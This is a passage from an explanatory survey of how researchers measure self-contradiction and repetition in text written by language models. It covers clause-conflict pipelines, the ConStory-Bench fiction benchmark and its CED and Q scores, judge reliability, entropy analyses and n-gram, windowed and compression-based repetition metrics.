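As Sami and colleagues gave their pipeline more context:

1. A program splits the policies into clauses. A language model adds a sentence to each clause, saying what it does and whom it applies to.
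2. For each clause, the program retrieves the 25 most promising partners. A language model first invents a statement that would contradict the clause, and the program favors clauses that resemble this statement as well as the original.
3. GPT-5 mini screens the pairs and keeps any that might conflict.
4. Another model reads each remaining pair together with the five clauses before and after each statement, then gives a verdict.

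The invented statement helps because a search by similarity can miss conflicting rules that use quite different words. The added sentences help for much the same reason. On its own, "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could refer to leave, overtime or purchases.

In one collection of local government policies, 1,755 clauses formed about 1.5 million pairs. The search reduced these to about 31,000, and the screening to 490. With GPT-5.1 doing the final check, the pipeline found 76 of 100 planted contradictions and raised five false alarms. When GPT-5.1 was given the same 490 pairs without their surrounding clauses, it found 81 but raised 29 false alarms. The surrounding clauses often contained an exception that resolved the apparent conflict. These totals leave out reports that matched a planted clause with the wrong clause, so a person checking the output would have more reports to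 read than the totals show.

To compare the pipeline fairly with whole-document prompting, As Sami and colleagues also scored it on contradictions within single documents. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low, was between 0.64 and 0.81, compared with 0.20 to 0.23 for a single prompt. Giving the final reader search tools, or having several models debate each pair, did no better than a single reading of the pair with its surrounding clauses.

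A pipeline cannot recover a pair of statements that it discards early. The earlier steps discarded eight of the 100 planted contradictions before GPT-5.1 read anything. A pipeline that compares pairs also cannot find three statements that conflict only when taken together.

### ConStory-Checker

For *Lost in Stories*, Li and colleagues built a pipeline for fiction called ConStory-Checker. It uses OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model, in four stages:

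1. The model scans the story once for each of five categories of error and extracts passages that are likely to conflict.
2. It compares these passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, it records its reasoning, the two quotations with their positions, and the type of error.
4. It puts the results into a report in a standard format.

The quotations let a person check each report without rereading the story. In one case, a character named Dorian has blue eyes in the first quotation, but he and his twin have matching emerald eyes in the second.

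The five categories contain 19 subtypes.

| Category | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot logic | Conflicting dates, conflicting durations, being in two places at once, effects without causes, illogical causes, abandoned plot elements |
| Characterization | Contradictory memories, implausible knowledge, changing skills, forgotten abilities |
| World-building and setting | Broken rules of the story's world, ignored social norms, changing geography |
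| Factual and detail consistency | Changing appearance, confused names, mismatched quantities |
| Narrative and style | Confused perspective, inconsistent tone, shifts in style |

Not all of the errors that ConStory-Checker counts are self-contradictions. A mysterious letter that is never mentioned again counts as an abandoned plot element, and a joke in the middle of a funeral counts as inconsistent tone, but neither involves two statements that cannot both be true. The results for separate categories can therefore be more informative than the totals.

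To validate the pipeline, Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-235B, write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors, 200 in each category. ConStory-Checker flagged 622 possible errors, and 550 of them matched deliberate ones, giving a precision of 0.884 and a recall of 0.550. Recall was lowest for narrative and style, at 0.35, and close to 0.6 in each of the other categories.

Two professional web novelists also read the stories, after studying the list of error types. The paper's text gives their recall as 17.1%, but its results table gives an average of 13.9%. Either way, ConStory-Checker found at least three times as many planted errors. However, the novelists were paid a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, which allows at most six minutes per story even if they worked ten hours a day. Their recall is a fair measure of hurried reading, but it is weak evidence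 of what a careful editor would find.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Most of these figures come from tests on errors that researchers planted, because measuring recall requires a complete list of the errors in a text, and nobody has such a list for an ordinary text. *CLASH* cites a review of 46 studies of conflicting regulations, in which 87% of the conflicts were synthetic.

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually create them by writing the opposite of one clear statement, while a model that loses track of a story may produce something vaguer. Li, Raheja and Kumar acknowledge that their planted contradictions do not always resemble the mistakes people make. Still, planted errors are not always obvious. People who evaluated the legal documents generated by Mantravadi and colleagues detected the contradictions in only 43% of cases.

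Attempts to plant an error can also fail to produce a genuine one. For *Finding Flawed Fictions*, a model took a fact from the first act of a story, rewrote the story as if that fact were false, and attached the new later acts to the original opening. This seems closer to a natural error, because everything after the opening follows from the wrong fact. But even after automatic filtering, human readers accepted only about 70% of the results as genuine errors. If only 70% of the 1,000 errors planted to test ConStory-Checker were genuine, and the 550 it detected were all among them, its recall would be about 0.79 instead of 0.55.

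Precision also depends on how many errors each story contains. The validation stories had five planted errors each, and ConStory-Checker made only 72 reports that matched no planted error across all 200 stories, or 0.36 per story. If each story had one real error instead, the same detector would average 0.55 correct reports and 0.36 false ones per story, and its precision would fall from 0.88 to 0.60.

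Even this estimate may not apply to ordinary stories. For several models in the main benchmark, ConStory-Checker reported fewer than 0.36 errors per story, so its false alarms on those models' stories must have been rarer. Some of the unmatched reports in the validation may have been side effects of planting the errors, or real errors that Qwen3 made by accident.

Researchers can also test a detector on unaltered documents. In one such test, As Sami and colleagues ran their pipeline on a university's regulations and a US federal personnel manual, then checked the most promising reports against the originals. They confirmed five real contradictions. For example, one university rule requires employees to be in pay status to receive any pay increase, yet it guarantees certain increases to people returning from unpaid leave. The test shows that the method can find natural contradictions, but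 not what share of them it finds.

### From errors to scores

To compare models, researchers turn the reports into a score. A model's CED is the average of the values for its separate stories:

CED of one story = errors / (words / 10,000)

A story of 8,000 words with two errors has a CED of 2 / 0.8 = 2.5. Li and colleagues give an example with five stories:

| Words | Errors | CED |
|---|---|---|
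| 8,000 | 2 | 2.50 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 800 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the last column is 1.43. The paper instead divides all six errors by all 32,800 words and gets 1.83, which does not follow its own formula. The difference comes from the shortest story, which counts as much as any other in the average but hardly affects the pooled figure. Because that story is so short, a single error in it would have given it a CED of 12.5.

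The errors in the formula can be counted in two ways. Wan and Chen (2026) report in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* that the code released with the benchmark counts how many of the 19 subtypes occur at least once. A story that confuses its characters' names ten times would therefore get the same score as one that does so once. Wan and Chen report this number as Subtype CED and add Instance CED, which counts every reported contradiction. For stories of about 10,000 words that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in one go, Subtype CED was 5.4 and Instance CED was 8.0.

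CED also becomes unreliable for very long stories, because the model acting as judge misses more errors. Wan and Chen saw CED fall by about 40% when stories from an early version of their writing system grew from 20,000 to 50,000 words, and fall again at 100,000. They attribute this to the judge, not to better writing. The same effect could partly explain why some models had lower CED on longer stories in the *ConWriter* tests.

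The remedy is to place a marker before roughly the last 10,000 words. The judge reads the whole story but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting statements comes after the marker. The judge then has a similar amount of text to check in stories of any length, and can still catch a sentence near the end that conflicts with anything earlier. The score no longer covers contradictions in which both statements come before the marker.

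The choice of judge also affects the score. *ConWriter* follows the original protocol with o4-mini, while *MUSE* (2026), another story-writing system, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a sample of 38 prompts. A lower CED in one paper than in another may reflect a more lenient judge or easier prompts.

A model can also lower its error count by writing less. CED is zero for any story without detected errors, whether it has 800 words or 8,000. To reward stories that reach the requested length, Li and colleagues introduced a second score:

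Q = words / (1 + errors)

For each prompt, the stories that different models wrote are ranked by Q. A model's Group Relative Rank is its average rank over all prompts, so lower is better.

Q gives length a great deal of weight. Compare a story of 9,000 words that has one error with a flawless story of 4,000 words:

- Longer story: Q = 9,000 / (1 + 1) = 4,500, CED = 1.11
- Shorter story: Q = 4,000 / (1 + 0) = 4,000, CED = 0

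Q ranks the longer story higher, although only the shorter one is consistent. A story with one error outranks a flawless one whenever it is more than twice as long. Even a 27,000-word story with five errors would have a Q of 4,500. Favoring length may be reasonable if someone asked for 9,000 words and got 4,000, but then Q measures compliance with the request as well as consistency. *ConWriter* handles this problem more openly by considering CED alongside output length.

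### Lies, changes and twists

Some conflicting statements are legitimate. A character may lie, a door may be locked in the morning and open at night, or the last chapter may overturn a claim made in the first. A detector that compares two quotations can easily flag any of these as an error.

Ahuja and colleagues found several such mistakes in the answers of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models treated bluffing and false friendliness as continuity errors. They misjudged how much time had passed or how many characters were still alive, and they sometimes objected to magic in fairy tales. In one story, a character says he will not try any suit more than once and then tries several suits. Claude called this a contradiction, although the character never tries the same suit twice.

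One of the examples Li and colleagues use to illustrate ConStory-Checker is also doubtful. The narrator lives beneath the ruins of a forgotten opera house, and nine paragraphs later the story describes a night when the opera house was "alive with anticipation". ConStory-Checker reports a conflict between a ruin and a working theater. But the later passage begins "It happened on a night when", which sounds like a memory from before the building fell into ruin, in which case the two descriptions are consistent.

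To avoid such mistakes, a detector would need a record of who believes each statement and when it holds. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) describes a memory for story-writing systems that tracks both. Suppose a lamp is broken, and Iona tells Tomas that it works. The memory records "the lamp works" as false in the story's world but as something Tomas believes. When Mara moves a key from a drawer into a hollow book, the system marks the drawer as the key's old location and adds the book as its current one. If Leo was away, his recorded beliefs about the key don't change. The paper uses these records to help a model write, but a detector could use them to compare two statements only when both describe the same world, or the same person's beliefs, at the same point in time.

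An unreliable narrator is harder to handle, because the reader learns everything about the story's world from someone who may be lying. If he says on page 3 that he never entered the house and describes its kitchen on page 90, his statements conflict. Whether the conflict is a mistake depends on whether the author intended it, and the evidence for that may be in a third passage far from both.

Deliberate reversals raise the same difficulty. Writers often make a planned twist explicit, for example by having a character admit the earlier lie. Li and colleagues note that their method does not distinguish surprise endings or withheld information from errors. Supplying five neighboring clauses worked for policies, where exceptions often appear next to the rule, but in a novel the explanation may come 200 pages later.

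Human authors use all of these devices, and they make real mistakes too. Watson's old war wound, for example, changes location between Sherlock Holmes stories. Running a detector on human-written fiction therefore gives a baseline. Ahuja and colleagues' best detector flagged continuity errors in 14% of one set of unedited tales and 31% of another. Without this baseline, a similar rate in generated stories could look like a weakness of the model that wrote them.

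## How often models contradict themselves, and where in the text

Li and colleagues built ConStory-Checker to score stories written for ConStory-Bench, a benchmark of 2,000 prompts they released in March 2026. Each story is supposed to run 8,000 to 10,000 words. One prompt, for example, is for a story about a pizza-shop manager in rural Alaska who meets a bull moose on a late-night delivery. The model gets only a minimal plot in 751 prompts, the opening of a story to continue in 432, an outline to expand in 422, and a fixed beginning and ending in 395.

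### Scores on ConStory-Bench

The table gives results for some of the systems, with Consistency Error Density (CED) in errors per 10,000 words. LongWriter-Zero is a model trained to write long texts, and DOME is a writing system that adds an outline and a memory to a model.

| System | CED | Average words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
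| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 4,949 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.537 | 6,237 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.541 | 3,724 | 0.15 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.669 | 13,393 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| DOME | 1.033 | 8,399 | 0.84 |
| Kimi-K2-2509 | 1.300 | 3,227 | 0.34 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

GPT-5-Reasoning had the lowest CED, and ConStory-Checker found about nine errors per hundred of its stories. MiniMax-M1-80k had the highest CED of the general-purpose models, about 30 times that of GPT-5-Reasoning.

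The models rank differently by number of errors per story. GPT-4o made as few errors per story as GPT-5, but its stories were only a seventh as long. MiniMax made about as many as Claude Sonnet 4.5, in stories a sixth as long. Only GPT-5, Claude, LongWriter-Zero and DOME reached 8,000 words in more than half of their stories, and GPT-4o never reached 3,000. GPT-4o's CED therefore comes from very short stories and may not predict well how it would do at the requested length.

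Models tended to make the most errors when the prompt gave them only a minimal plot. CED was highest on these prompts for 21 of the 33 systems that Li and colleagues compared by type of task. Claude's CED was 0.67 on these prompts and 0.39 when it continued an existing opening. GPT-5 was an exception, with its highest CED (0.19) on stories with a fixed beginning and ending.

### Later models and other judges

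These models date from 2024 and 2025. In 2026, *MUSE* and Wan and Chen tested several of their successors on prompts from the same benchmark, but with different judges. The scores below are for stories the models wrote without a special writing system. The last two scores are the number of the 19 error types that occur in each story, counted as in the benchmark's released code.

| Model | CED | Prompts | Judge |
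|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.067 | 38 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.193 | 38 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.199 | 38 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.520 | 38 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.428 | 100 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6.225 | 100 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |

The four scores from *MUSE* are based on very few errors. If GPT-5.5's 38 stories averaged 9,000 words, a CED of 0.067 would mean about two errors across all 38. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score is also identical to the one Li and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

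Differences between the judges and their instructions probably explain much of the gap in the table, where GPT-5.6 Luna has about 80 times as many errors as GPT-5.5. Wan and Chen's judge reports only errors that come after a marker in the text. In stories of 10,000 words, the marker stands before the first chapter, so the judge has to check the whole story. When Wan and Chen left the marker out of 20 stories but kept the instructions, the judge reported about a third as many errors. They checked the reports by hand and found them about equally accurate in both cases, but the judge had caught 91% of the confirmed errors with the marker and 38% without it.

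The judge's count can also be too high. Wan and Chen inserted 24 pairs of statements that agreed with each other, and the judge reported six of them as the type of contradiction being tested. When they inserted real contradictions, the judge counted each one under about four types of error on average, so a single contradiction can be counted four times in a story's score. If the judge treats natural contradictions the same way, Luna's CED of 5.4 would correspond to between one and two contradictions per 10,000 words.

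*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* also used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, but reports much lower scores. GPT-5 wrote those stories in segments, and a memory system supplied facts from earlier segments. CED was 0.185 with the best memory system and 1.125 with one of the others, so scores can differ widely even with the same writer and judge. CED is useful for comparing models within one study, but it doesn't give a reliable absolute rate of contradiction.

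### Plot holes in human-written stories

Li and colleagues give no baseline CED for human-written stories, but Ahuja and colleagues compared shorter texts by humans and models.

They looked for continuity errors, a kind of plot hole that they define in logical terms. Let F be the set of all statements that are true in a story f, and set one of them, φ, aside. If the remaining statements imply that φ is false, then φ is a continuity error:

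isTrue(f, F \ {φ}) ⟹ isTrue(f, ¬φ)

In the Harrow Street passage, the claim that the library has never closed for more than a day implies that it did not close for six weeks in 1978. The definition also covers three statements that conflict only when taken together. A broader version adds the reader's general knowledge to F, because stories leave out much of what readers need to know.

Ahuja and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as their detector, with a second prompt to verify any error it reported. It correctly judged 74% of a set of stories, some with planted errors, compared with 76% for a group of nine English majors. They then had several models summarize fairy tales or retell them in a modern setting, and ran the detector on the originals and the new versions.

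| Task | Original tales with a reported error | Models' versions with a reported error |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of about 1,000 words | 31% | 45% for the best model, GPT-4o |
| Modern retelling | 14% | 27% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) to 53% (GPT-4o-mini) |

Many errors in the summaries came from leaving out an event that later events depended on. In one tale, a dragon is in a year-long sleep until his brothers wake him, and he then chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary omitted the waking, so the dragon chased the prince while supposedly asleep. In the retellings, models sometimes moved a talking horse to the present day, where no character found it surprising.

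The originals are a good baseline because they have much the same plots as the new versions. But both tasks can lead to errors that a model might not make in its own story. The detector also tended to flag magic as an error, which could make its count too high when magical events occur in a modern setting. Some of the errors it reported in the originals must be false alarms, so the difference between the rates is more informative than either rate alone. The models are from 2024, and the comparison is weak evidence of how well a current model would do against a novelist.

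### Errors and length

Longer stories in ConStory-Bench had more errors. The correlation between length and the number of errors was 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, where 1 would be a perfect linear increase. Li and colleagues plotted average error counts for groups of stories of similar length, and the correlations probably describe these averages rather than individual stories. DeepSeek averaged 0.15 errors per story, so at least 85% of its stories had none, and length could hardly have predicted each story's count so closely.

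A correlation of 0.973 means that DeepSeek's averages rose very steadily, though not necessarily steeply. Claude's lower correlation may be partly due to chance, because only 133 of its 1,998 stories had fewer than 5,000 words, which leaves little data for the shorter groups. If the number of errors increases in proportion to length, their density stays the same.

Wan and Chen tested whether this holds for whole books. They had models write up to 100,000 words, chapter by chapter, and counted the contradictions in roughly the last 10,000 words, including conflicts with anything earlier. In one of their setups, the model saw an outline and a summary of the story so far, which it rewrote after every chapter. The table gives this setup's contradictions per 10,000 words, excluding abandoned plot elements, which the judge looked for throughout the book.

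| Length of story | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 8.49 | 5.79 |
| 20,000 words | 10.21 | 7.78 |
| 50,000 words | 10.25 | 7.43 |
| 100,000 words | 10.64 | 7.43 |

The end of a 100,000-word story can conflict with about 90,000 words of earlier text. Yet the density of errors in stories of that length was only about a quarter higher than in the shortest stories, and most of the increase came between 10,000 and 20,000 words. The judge noticed obvious contradictions even when they were far apart. Wan and Chen planted 120 of them, some with more than 100,000 words between the two statements, and the judge reported every one under at least one category of error. It may still have missed subtler contradictions.

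One of Luna's stories shows how a contradiction can arise across a long book. In it, a videotape implants false memories in anyone born after 1990, so the characters' birth dates matter to the plot. In Chapter 13, Dr. Vale gives her year of birth as 1961. The summary for a later chapter puts it at "approximately 1963", and in Chapter 38 her date of birth is 6 February 1963. Luna was working from its own summary, which the new date matches.

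### Which details go wrong

Most of the errors in ConStory-Bench concern factual details, such as names, numbers and appearances, or the timeline and logic of the plot. These two categories make up 80% to 90% of the errors by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax. Characterization errors are much rarer. ConStory-Checker found planted characterization errors about as often as planted factual errors, so this difference is probably real. It was worse at finding style errors, which may be more common than the scores suggest.

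The newer models in Wan and Chen's study had similar weaknesses. When GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a 10,000-word story in one go, about two-thirds of their errors were in the same two categories. Mismatched quantities were the most common error for both, at about 1.6 per 10,000 words. Conflicting durations, broken rules of the story's world and contradictory memories came next, at about one each. Forgotten abilities were rare.

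Numerical errors may rank first partly because numbers are easy to contradict and easy to check. Giving a character two different ages on the same day must be a mistake, but a shy character who suddenly makes a speech may have become braver. More than half of the errors that Wan and Chen's judge put in the timeline category were abandoned plot elements, effects without causes or illogical causes, so that category is not mainly about time.

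Errors of different types also tended to occur in the same stories. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.304 between factual errors and characterization errors, and 0.255 between factual errors and world-building errors. They suggest that these errors have common causes. But the correlations are weak, and some correlation would appear anyway if the judge counted one contradiction under several types. Differences in story length would also produce some, because longer stories have more room for every type of error.

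### Where contradictions appear

For each contradiction, ConStory-Checker records the passage that establishes a fact and the passage that conflicts with it. The table gives the average position of each, as a percentage of the story's length, and the average distance between them.

| Type of error | Fact | Contradiction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting dates | 22.6% | 48.9% | 29.7% |
| Changing geography | 20.4% | 39.2% | 31.0% |
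| Contradictory memories | 21.8% | 38.2% | 25.4% |
| Mismatched quantities | 23.4% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| Broken rules of the story's world | 23.7% | 39.4% | 23.4% |
| Confused names | 21.6% | 34.4% | 23.3% |
| Confused perspective | 13.7% | 12.2% | 4.7% |

For every type except confused perspective, the contradiction appears on average between 34% and 49% of the way through the story. This doesn't mean errors cluster there, because errors spread evenly over the first four-fifths of a story would also have an average position of 40%.

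ConStory-Checker must sometimes have labelled the earlier passage as the contradiction and the later one as the fact. If the contradiction always came second, the average gap would equal the difference between the two average positions. For geography, that difference is 18.8 points, but the average gap is 31.0. The average position of the later passage, whichever label it has, is half the sum of the two average positions and the average gap. For geography, this is (20.4 + 39.2 + 31.0) / 2, or 45.3%. It lies between 40% and 51% for all types except confused perspective.

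These contradictions appear earlier than they would if any two places in a story were equally likely to conflict. In that case, the later place would be, on average, 67% of the way through. Models may make more errors in the first half, or the judge may find more of them there, for example because it lists the first few contradictions it finds and then stops.

The gap between two conflicting passages depends on the type of error. In a 9,000-word story, the average gap would be about 2,800 words for geography and about 420 for confused perspective. A narrator's switch from "I" to "he" conflicts with the sentences nearby, but a date may conflict with one from several chapters earlier. Li and colleagues conclude that models need better long-range memory to keep dates and places consistent, while a local check could catch many errors of perspective.

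The figures for single models are less reliable. For example, the average gap for broken rules of the story's world was 0.8% for GPT-5 and 28.1% for Claude, but GPT-5 made only about five world-building errors of any kind across 1,990 stories.

### Are models less certain when they make an error?

Li and colleagues also examined how uncertain two open models were when they wrote the passages with errors. They measured this by entropy, the average surprise of the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

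H = −Σ p log₂ p

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. The four words that could follow "So long and thanks for" give about 1.75 bits.

For Qwen3-4B, entropy averaged 1.07 bits per token over whole stories and 1.28 bits in passages with errors, a 19% increase. For Qwen3-30B, the averages were 1.14 and 1.28 bits, a 12% increase. Li and colleagues infer that "the model does not err unknowingly" but tends to choose wrongly when it is uncertain. They propose that a writing system should check its work whenever entropy rises above a threshold.

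A simpler explanation is that most of the errors involve names, numbers, dates or descriptions, which can be hard to predict even when they are right. Many years could follow "She was born in", but the word after "in front" is almost certainly "of". Whole stories contain many more predictable words like "of".

The difference is also small enough that a single open choice could account for it. In a 20-token sentence, Qwen3-4B's extra 0.21 bits per token add up to about 4 bits, which is the entropy of a choice among 16 equally likely names.

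Li and colleagues compare the entropy of contradictory sentences with that of the whole text, which can't separate uncertainty about an established fact from the ordinary unpredictability of names and numbers. A better test would compare sentences that contradict an earlier fact with sentences that repeat one correctly. If a story says that Ana is nine, a model that keeps track of her age should predict it with little uncertainty the next time it comes up. Higher entropy in the contradictory sentences than in the correct ones would support Li and colleagues' interpretation.

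Even a real difference in entropy might not be useful for flagging errors. Qwen3-4B's stories had about 4,900 words, or roughly 250 sentences, and fewer than one detected error on average. If a tenth of the correct sentences exceeded the entropy threshold, each story would have about 25 false alarms.

### Accuracy in long factual answers

Generated non-fiction contains contradictions too. *ReportLogic* found them in failed research reports. Other studies of factual writing have measured whether each claim is true, not whether the claims agree with one another.

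*Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (Tu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) broke long answers into individual claims and found that later sentences tended to be less accurate and contained more unsupported claims. The models included GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, all now outdated.

The researchers also had the models judge their own claims. The models rejected some supported claims, but they also correctly labeled some unsupported ones as incorrect. A model can therefore write a claim that it would reject if asked about it separately, which is more direct evidence than entropy that models sometimes make errors they could have detected. The number of unsupported claims could increase even when the models' ability to judge them changed little.

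The decline may occur because early errors lead to later ones, or because a model uses the facts it knows best first and then turns to less certain details. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) favors the second explanation, which it calls "facts exhaustion". In one experiment, the researchers changed whether the first sentence was factually correct and had the model continue. If early errors caused later ones, a false first sentence should have made the rest less accurate, but the change slightly raised accuracy. In one example, the model wrote a shorter answer and left out details such as a birth date, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong.

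Running out of facts can't explain contradictions in fiction in the same way, because the model can always invent more details. Later sentences can contradict any detail it invents. A late error in a biography may not conflict with anything else in the text, so a biography can become less accurate toward the end and still be consistent.

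## How repetition is measured, from repeated words to repeated ideas

A program can find verbatim repetition just by comparing words, which makes it much easier to detect than contradiction. Semantic repetition is harder to detect because the program has to compare ideas.

### Counting repeated word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. The n-gram repetition rate is the share of a text's n-grams that are not distinct:

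repetition rate = 1 − (distinct n-grams / all n-grams)

Some researchers instead report the fraction in brackets, called distinct-n. A high distinct-n means little repetition. Seq-Rep-4 is the repetition rate for four-word sequences.

The sentence "The lamp was lit and the lamp was warm" has eight two-word sequences. "The lamp" and "lamp was" each occur twice, so only six are distinct, and the repetition rate is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25.

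| Words in sequence | All sequences | Distinct sequences | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Counting repeated single words gives a high repetition rate because any English text has to reuse words like "the" and "was". Counting repeated four-word sequences mostly avoids this problem, but it misses shorter repetitions such as "the lamp was".

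They also miss paraphrases. The Harrow Street passage has 69 words and therefore 66 four-word sequences. Sentence 5, an exact copy of sentence 2, adds eight repeated sequences, for a rate of 8/66, or 0.12. Sentence 6, which rewords sentence 3, adds none. Deleting sentence 6 would raise the rate to 8/57, or 0.14. Padding a text with paraphrases can therefore improve a model's score.

The rate also rises with length, because common words and phrases have more chances to recur. A novel of 100,000 words that uses 8,000 different words has a repetition rate of 0.92 for single words, but that alone doesn't make it more repetitive than the sentence about the lamp. A fair comparison needs texts, or excerpts, of about the same length.

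Some scores that use n-grams detect little except loops. Argese, Lisena and Troncy (2026), in *Hallucination or Creativity*, evaluated stories that a model wrote to explain scientific papers. One part of their score is 1 minus the most frequent three-word sequence's share of all three-word sequences. Suppose a 500-word story has no repeated three-word sequences, and someone pastes a second copy after the first. The repetition rate rises to 0.50, but no sequence occurs more than twice among the 998, so the score is 0.998, almost perfect.

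The researchers compared two versions of their model on 76 stories. When they read the output, they found the first version consistently redundant and the second denser and more controlled. Their redundancy score rose only from 0.893 to 0.903. They had designed it to catch obvious loops, and it detects little else.

### Finding where repetition starts

A single repetition rate for a whole text can hide a serious failure. Suppose a 5,000-word text has no repeated four-word sequences until the last 100 words, which are one five-word phrase written 20 times. The rate for the whole text is less than 2%.

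The remedy is to calculate the rate in a rolling window, a short stretch that moves through the text. Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, for models that listen and speak at the same time. They calculated Seq-Rep-4 for 32 words of a model's output, then moved ahead 16 words and calculated it again. Each window contains 29 four-word sequences, and they called a window repetitive if its rate was at least 0.30, which requires at least nine repeats. In one window just above this threshold, the model said "you can just kind of get away" three times. A window inside the loop of the 5,000-word text would score 0.83.

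Under this definition, repetition begins at the first of two consecutive repetitive windows, so a single emphatic phrase does not count. The number of failures depends on the threshold. In 20 long conversations with a model called Moshi, the method found repetition in 17 at a threshold of 0.20, 14 at 0.30 and 11 at 0.40.

A fixed window removes the effect of text length, but it can't detect repetitions that are further apart than the window is long. A paragraph on page 2 could reappear on page 40 without changing the score of any window.

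Perplexity cannot replace these measures. A loop is easy to predict, so it gets a low perplexity, which usually counts as a good sign. In one example from Kim and colleagues, GPT-2 assigned a perplexity of 4.5 to gibberish consisting mostly of the word "a" and 68.9 to an ordinary greeting followed by small talk.

### Compression

Compression programs such as gzip shorten a file partly by replacing a repeated string with a pointer to an earlier occurrence. The compression ratio (original size divided by compressed size) therefore tends to rise with repetition. The ratio reflects repeated strings of many lengths, so nobody has to choose an n-gram length.

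However, gzip only finds repeats within the last 32 kilobytes of text, or about 5,500 English words. If a novel repeated a whole chapter 50 pages later, the compression ratio would hardly change. The program also saves space by giving common characters shorter codes, so even a text that never repeats a phrase will compress.

Ordinary language is highly predictable. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) cites an estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that printed English is about 80% redundant. A letter conveys about 1 bit of information, although 26 letters and a space could carry up to 4.8 bits each. "Redundant" here means predictable rather than repetitive. The "u" after a "q" is redundant, for example, even though it repeats nothing. A compression ratio therefore means little without a baseline from human writing.

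*MultiGhostBench* provides such a baseline for whole books. The generated English books had average ratios between 2.68 and 2.82, depending on which of five models wrote them, and human-written books had 2.65. The differences between languages were much larger, with ratios of 3.63 to 3.98 for generated books in Russian and 2.27 to 2.56 in Chinese. Some of this difference probably comes from how computers store text. A Cyrillic letter usually takes two bytes, and the first is almost always one of the same two values, which makes Russian text easy to compress.

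Another measure in the same study, based on the share of distinct n-grams, separated the English books more clearly. The human-written books scored 2.14, while the models' books scored between 1.29 and 1.65. Phrases that recur several chapters apart could explain why the two measures disagree, because they lower n-gram diversity but are too far apart for gzip to detect. Differences in book length may also have contributed.

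Genre also matters. *Towards Green Text Generation* (van den Bosch, 2026), a study of ways to save energy, used Mistral-7B to continue the openings of 100 Wikipedia articles, 100 medical papers and 100 EU legal documents, adding 100 tokens to each. The ratios below are converted so that a higher number means more compression.

| Genre | Four-token sequences repeated within a text | Four-token sequences shared with another text | Compression ratio of all texts joined together |
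|---|---|---|---|
| General | 29.6% | 26.7% | 3.4 |
| Medical | 21.2% | 14.9% | 3.0 |
| Legal | 12.1% | 73.6% | 5.6 |

The legal texts repeated themselves the least but compressed the most when joined, because they share much standard wording. A high ratio for a collection can therefore mean that its documents resemble one another, even if none of them is repetitive. Genre alone may not explain the differences in repetition within texts. Mistral used greedy decoding, which is prone to repetition, and may have looped more often after some openings than others.

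### Reuse in novels and generated stories

Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, measured repetition by counting blocks of characters of every length. The word "banana" has five two-letter blocks: "ba", "an", "na", "an" and "na". Three are distinct, so there are two repeats. The three-letter blocks include one repeat, because "ana" occurs twice, and the longer blocks include none.

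*The Hermit of Far End*, a novel of about 590,000 characters, repeats some long blocks of text, of nearly 60 characters. In a shuffled version of the novel, the number of repeats falls sharply as the blocks get longer.

The raw counts depend heavily on the length of the text, so Tanaka-Ishii studied how quickly repetition fades as blocks get longer. Suppose one picks two blocks of length m at random from the text. If p is the share of blocks that are of a particular type, the probability that the two are identical is the sum of p² over all types. The second-order Rényi entropy turns this probability into bits:

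H₂(m) = −log₂ Σ p²

In a random sequence, doubling the length of the blocks doubles this entropy. It grows more slowly in real text because many longer blocks still match other parts of the text. One model of this growth, after a correction for the text's limited length, makes the entropy proportional to m^β, where m is the block length. A lower β means that repetition fades more slowly as blocks get longer.

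The study used 100 stories by each of four GPT models, which had to write each story in 20 parts. For each model, it also used 100 human-written texts of similar length from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old books.

| Model | Average length in characters | β for the model | β for human texts of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35,000 | 0.347 | 0.414 |
| GPT-4o mini | 111,000 | 0.424 | 0.406 |
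| GPT-5 mini | 347,000 | 0.505 | 0.396 |
| GPT-5 | 601,000 | 0.485 | 0.371 |

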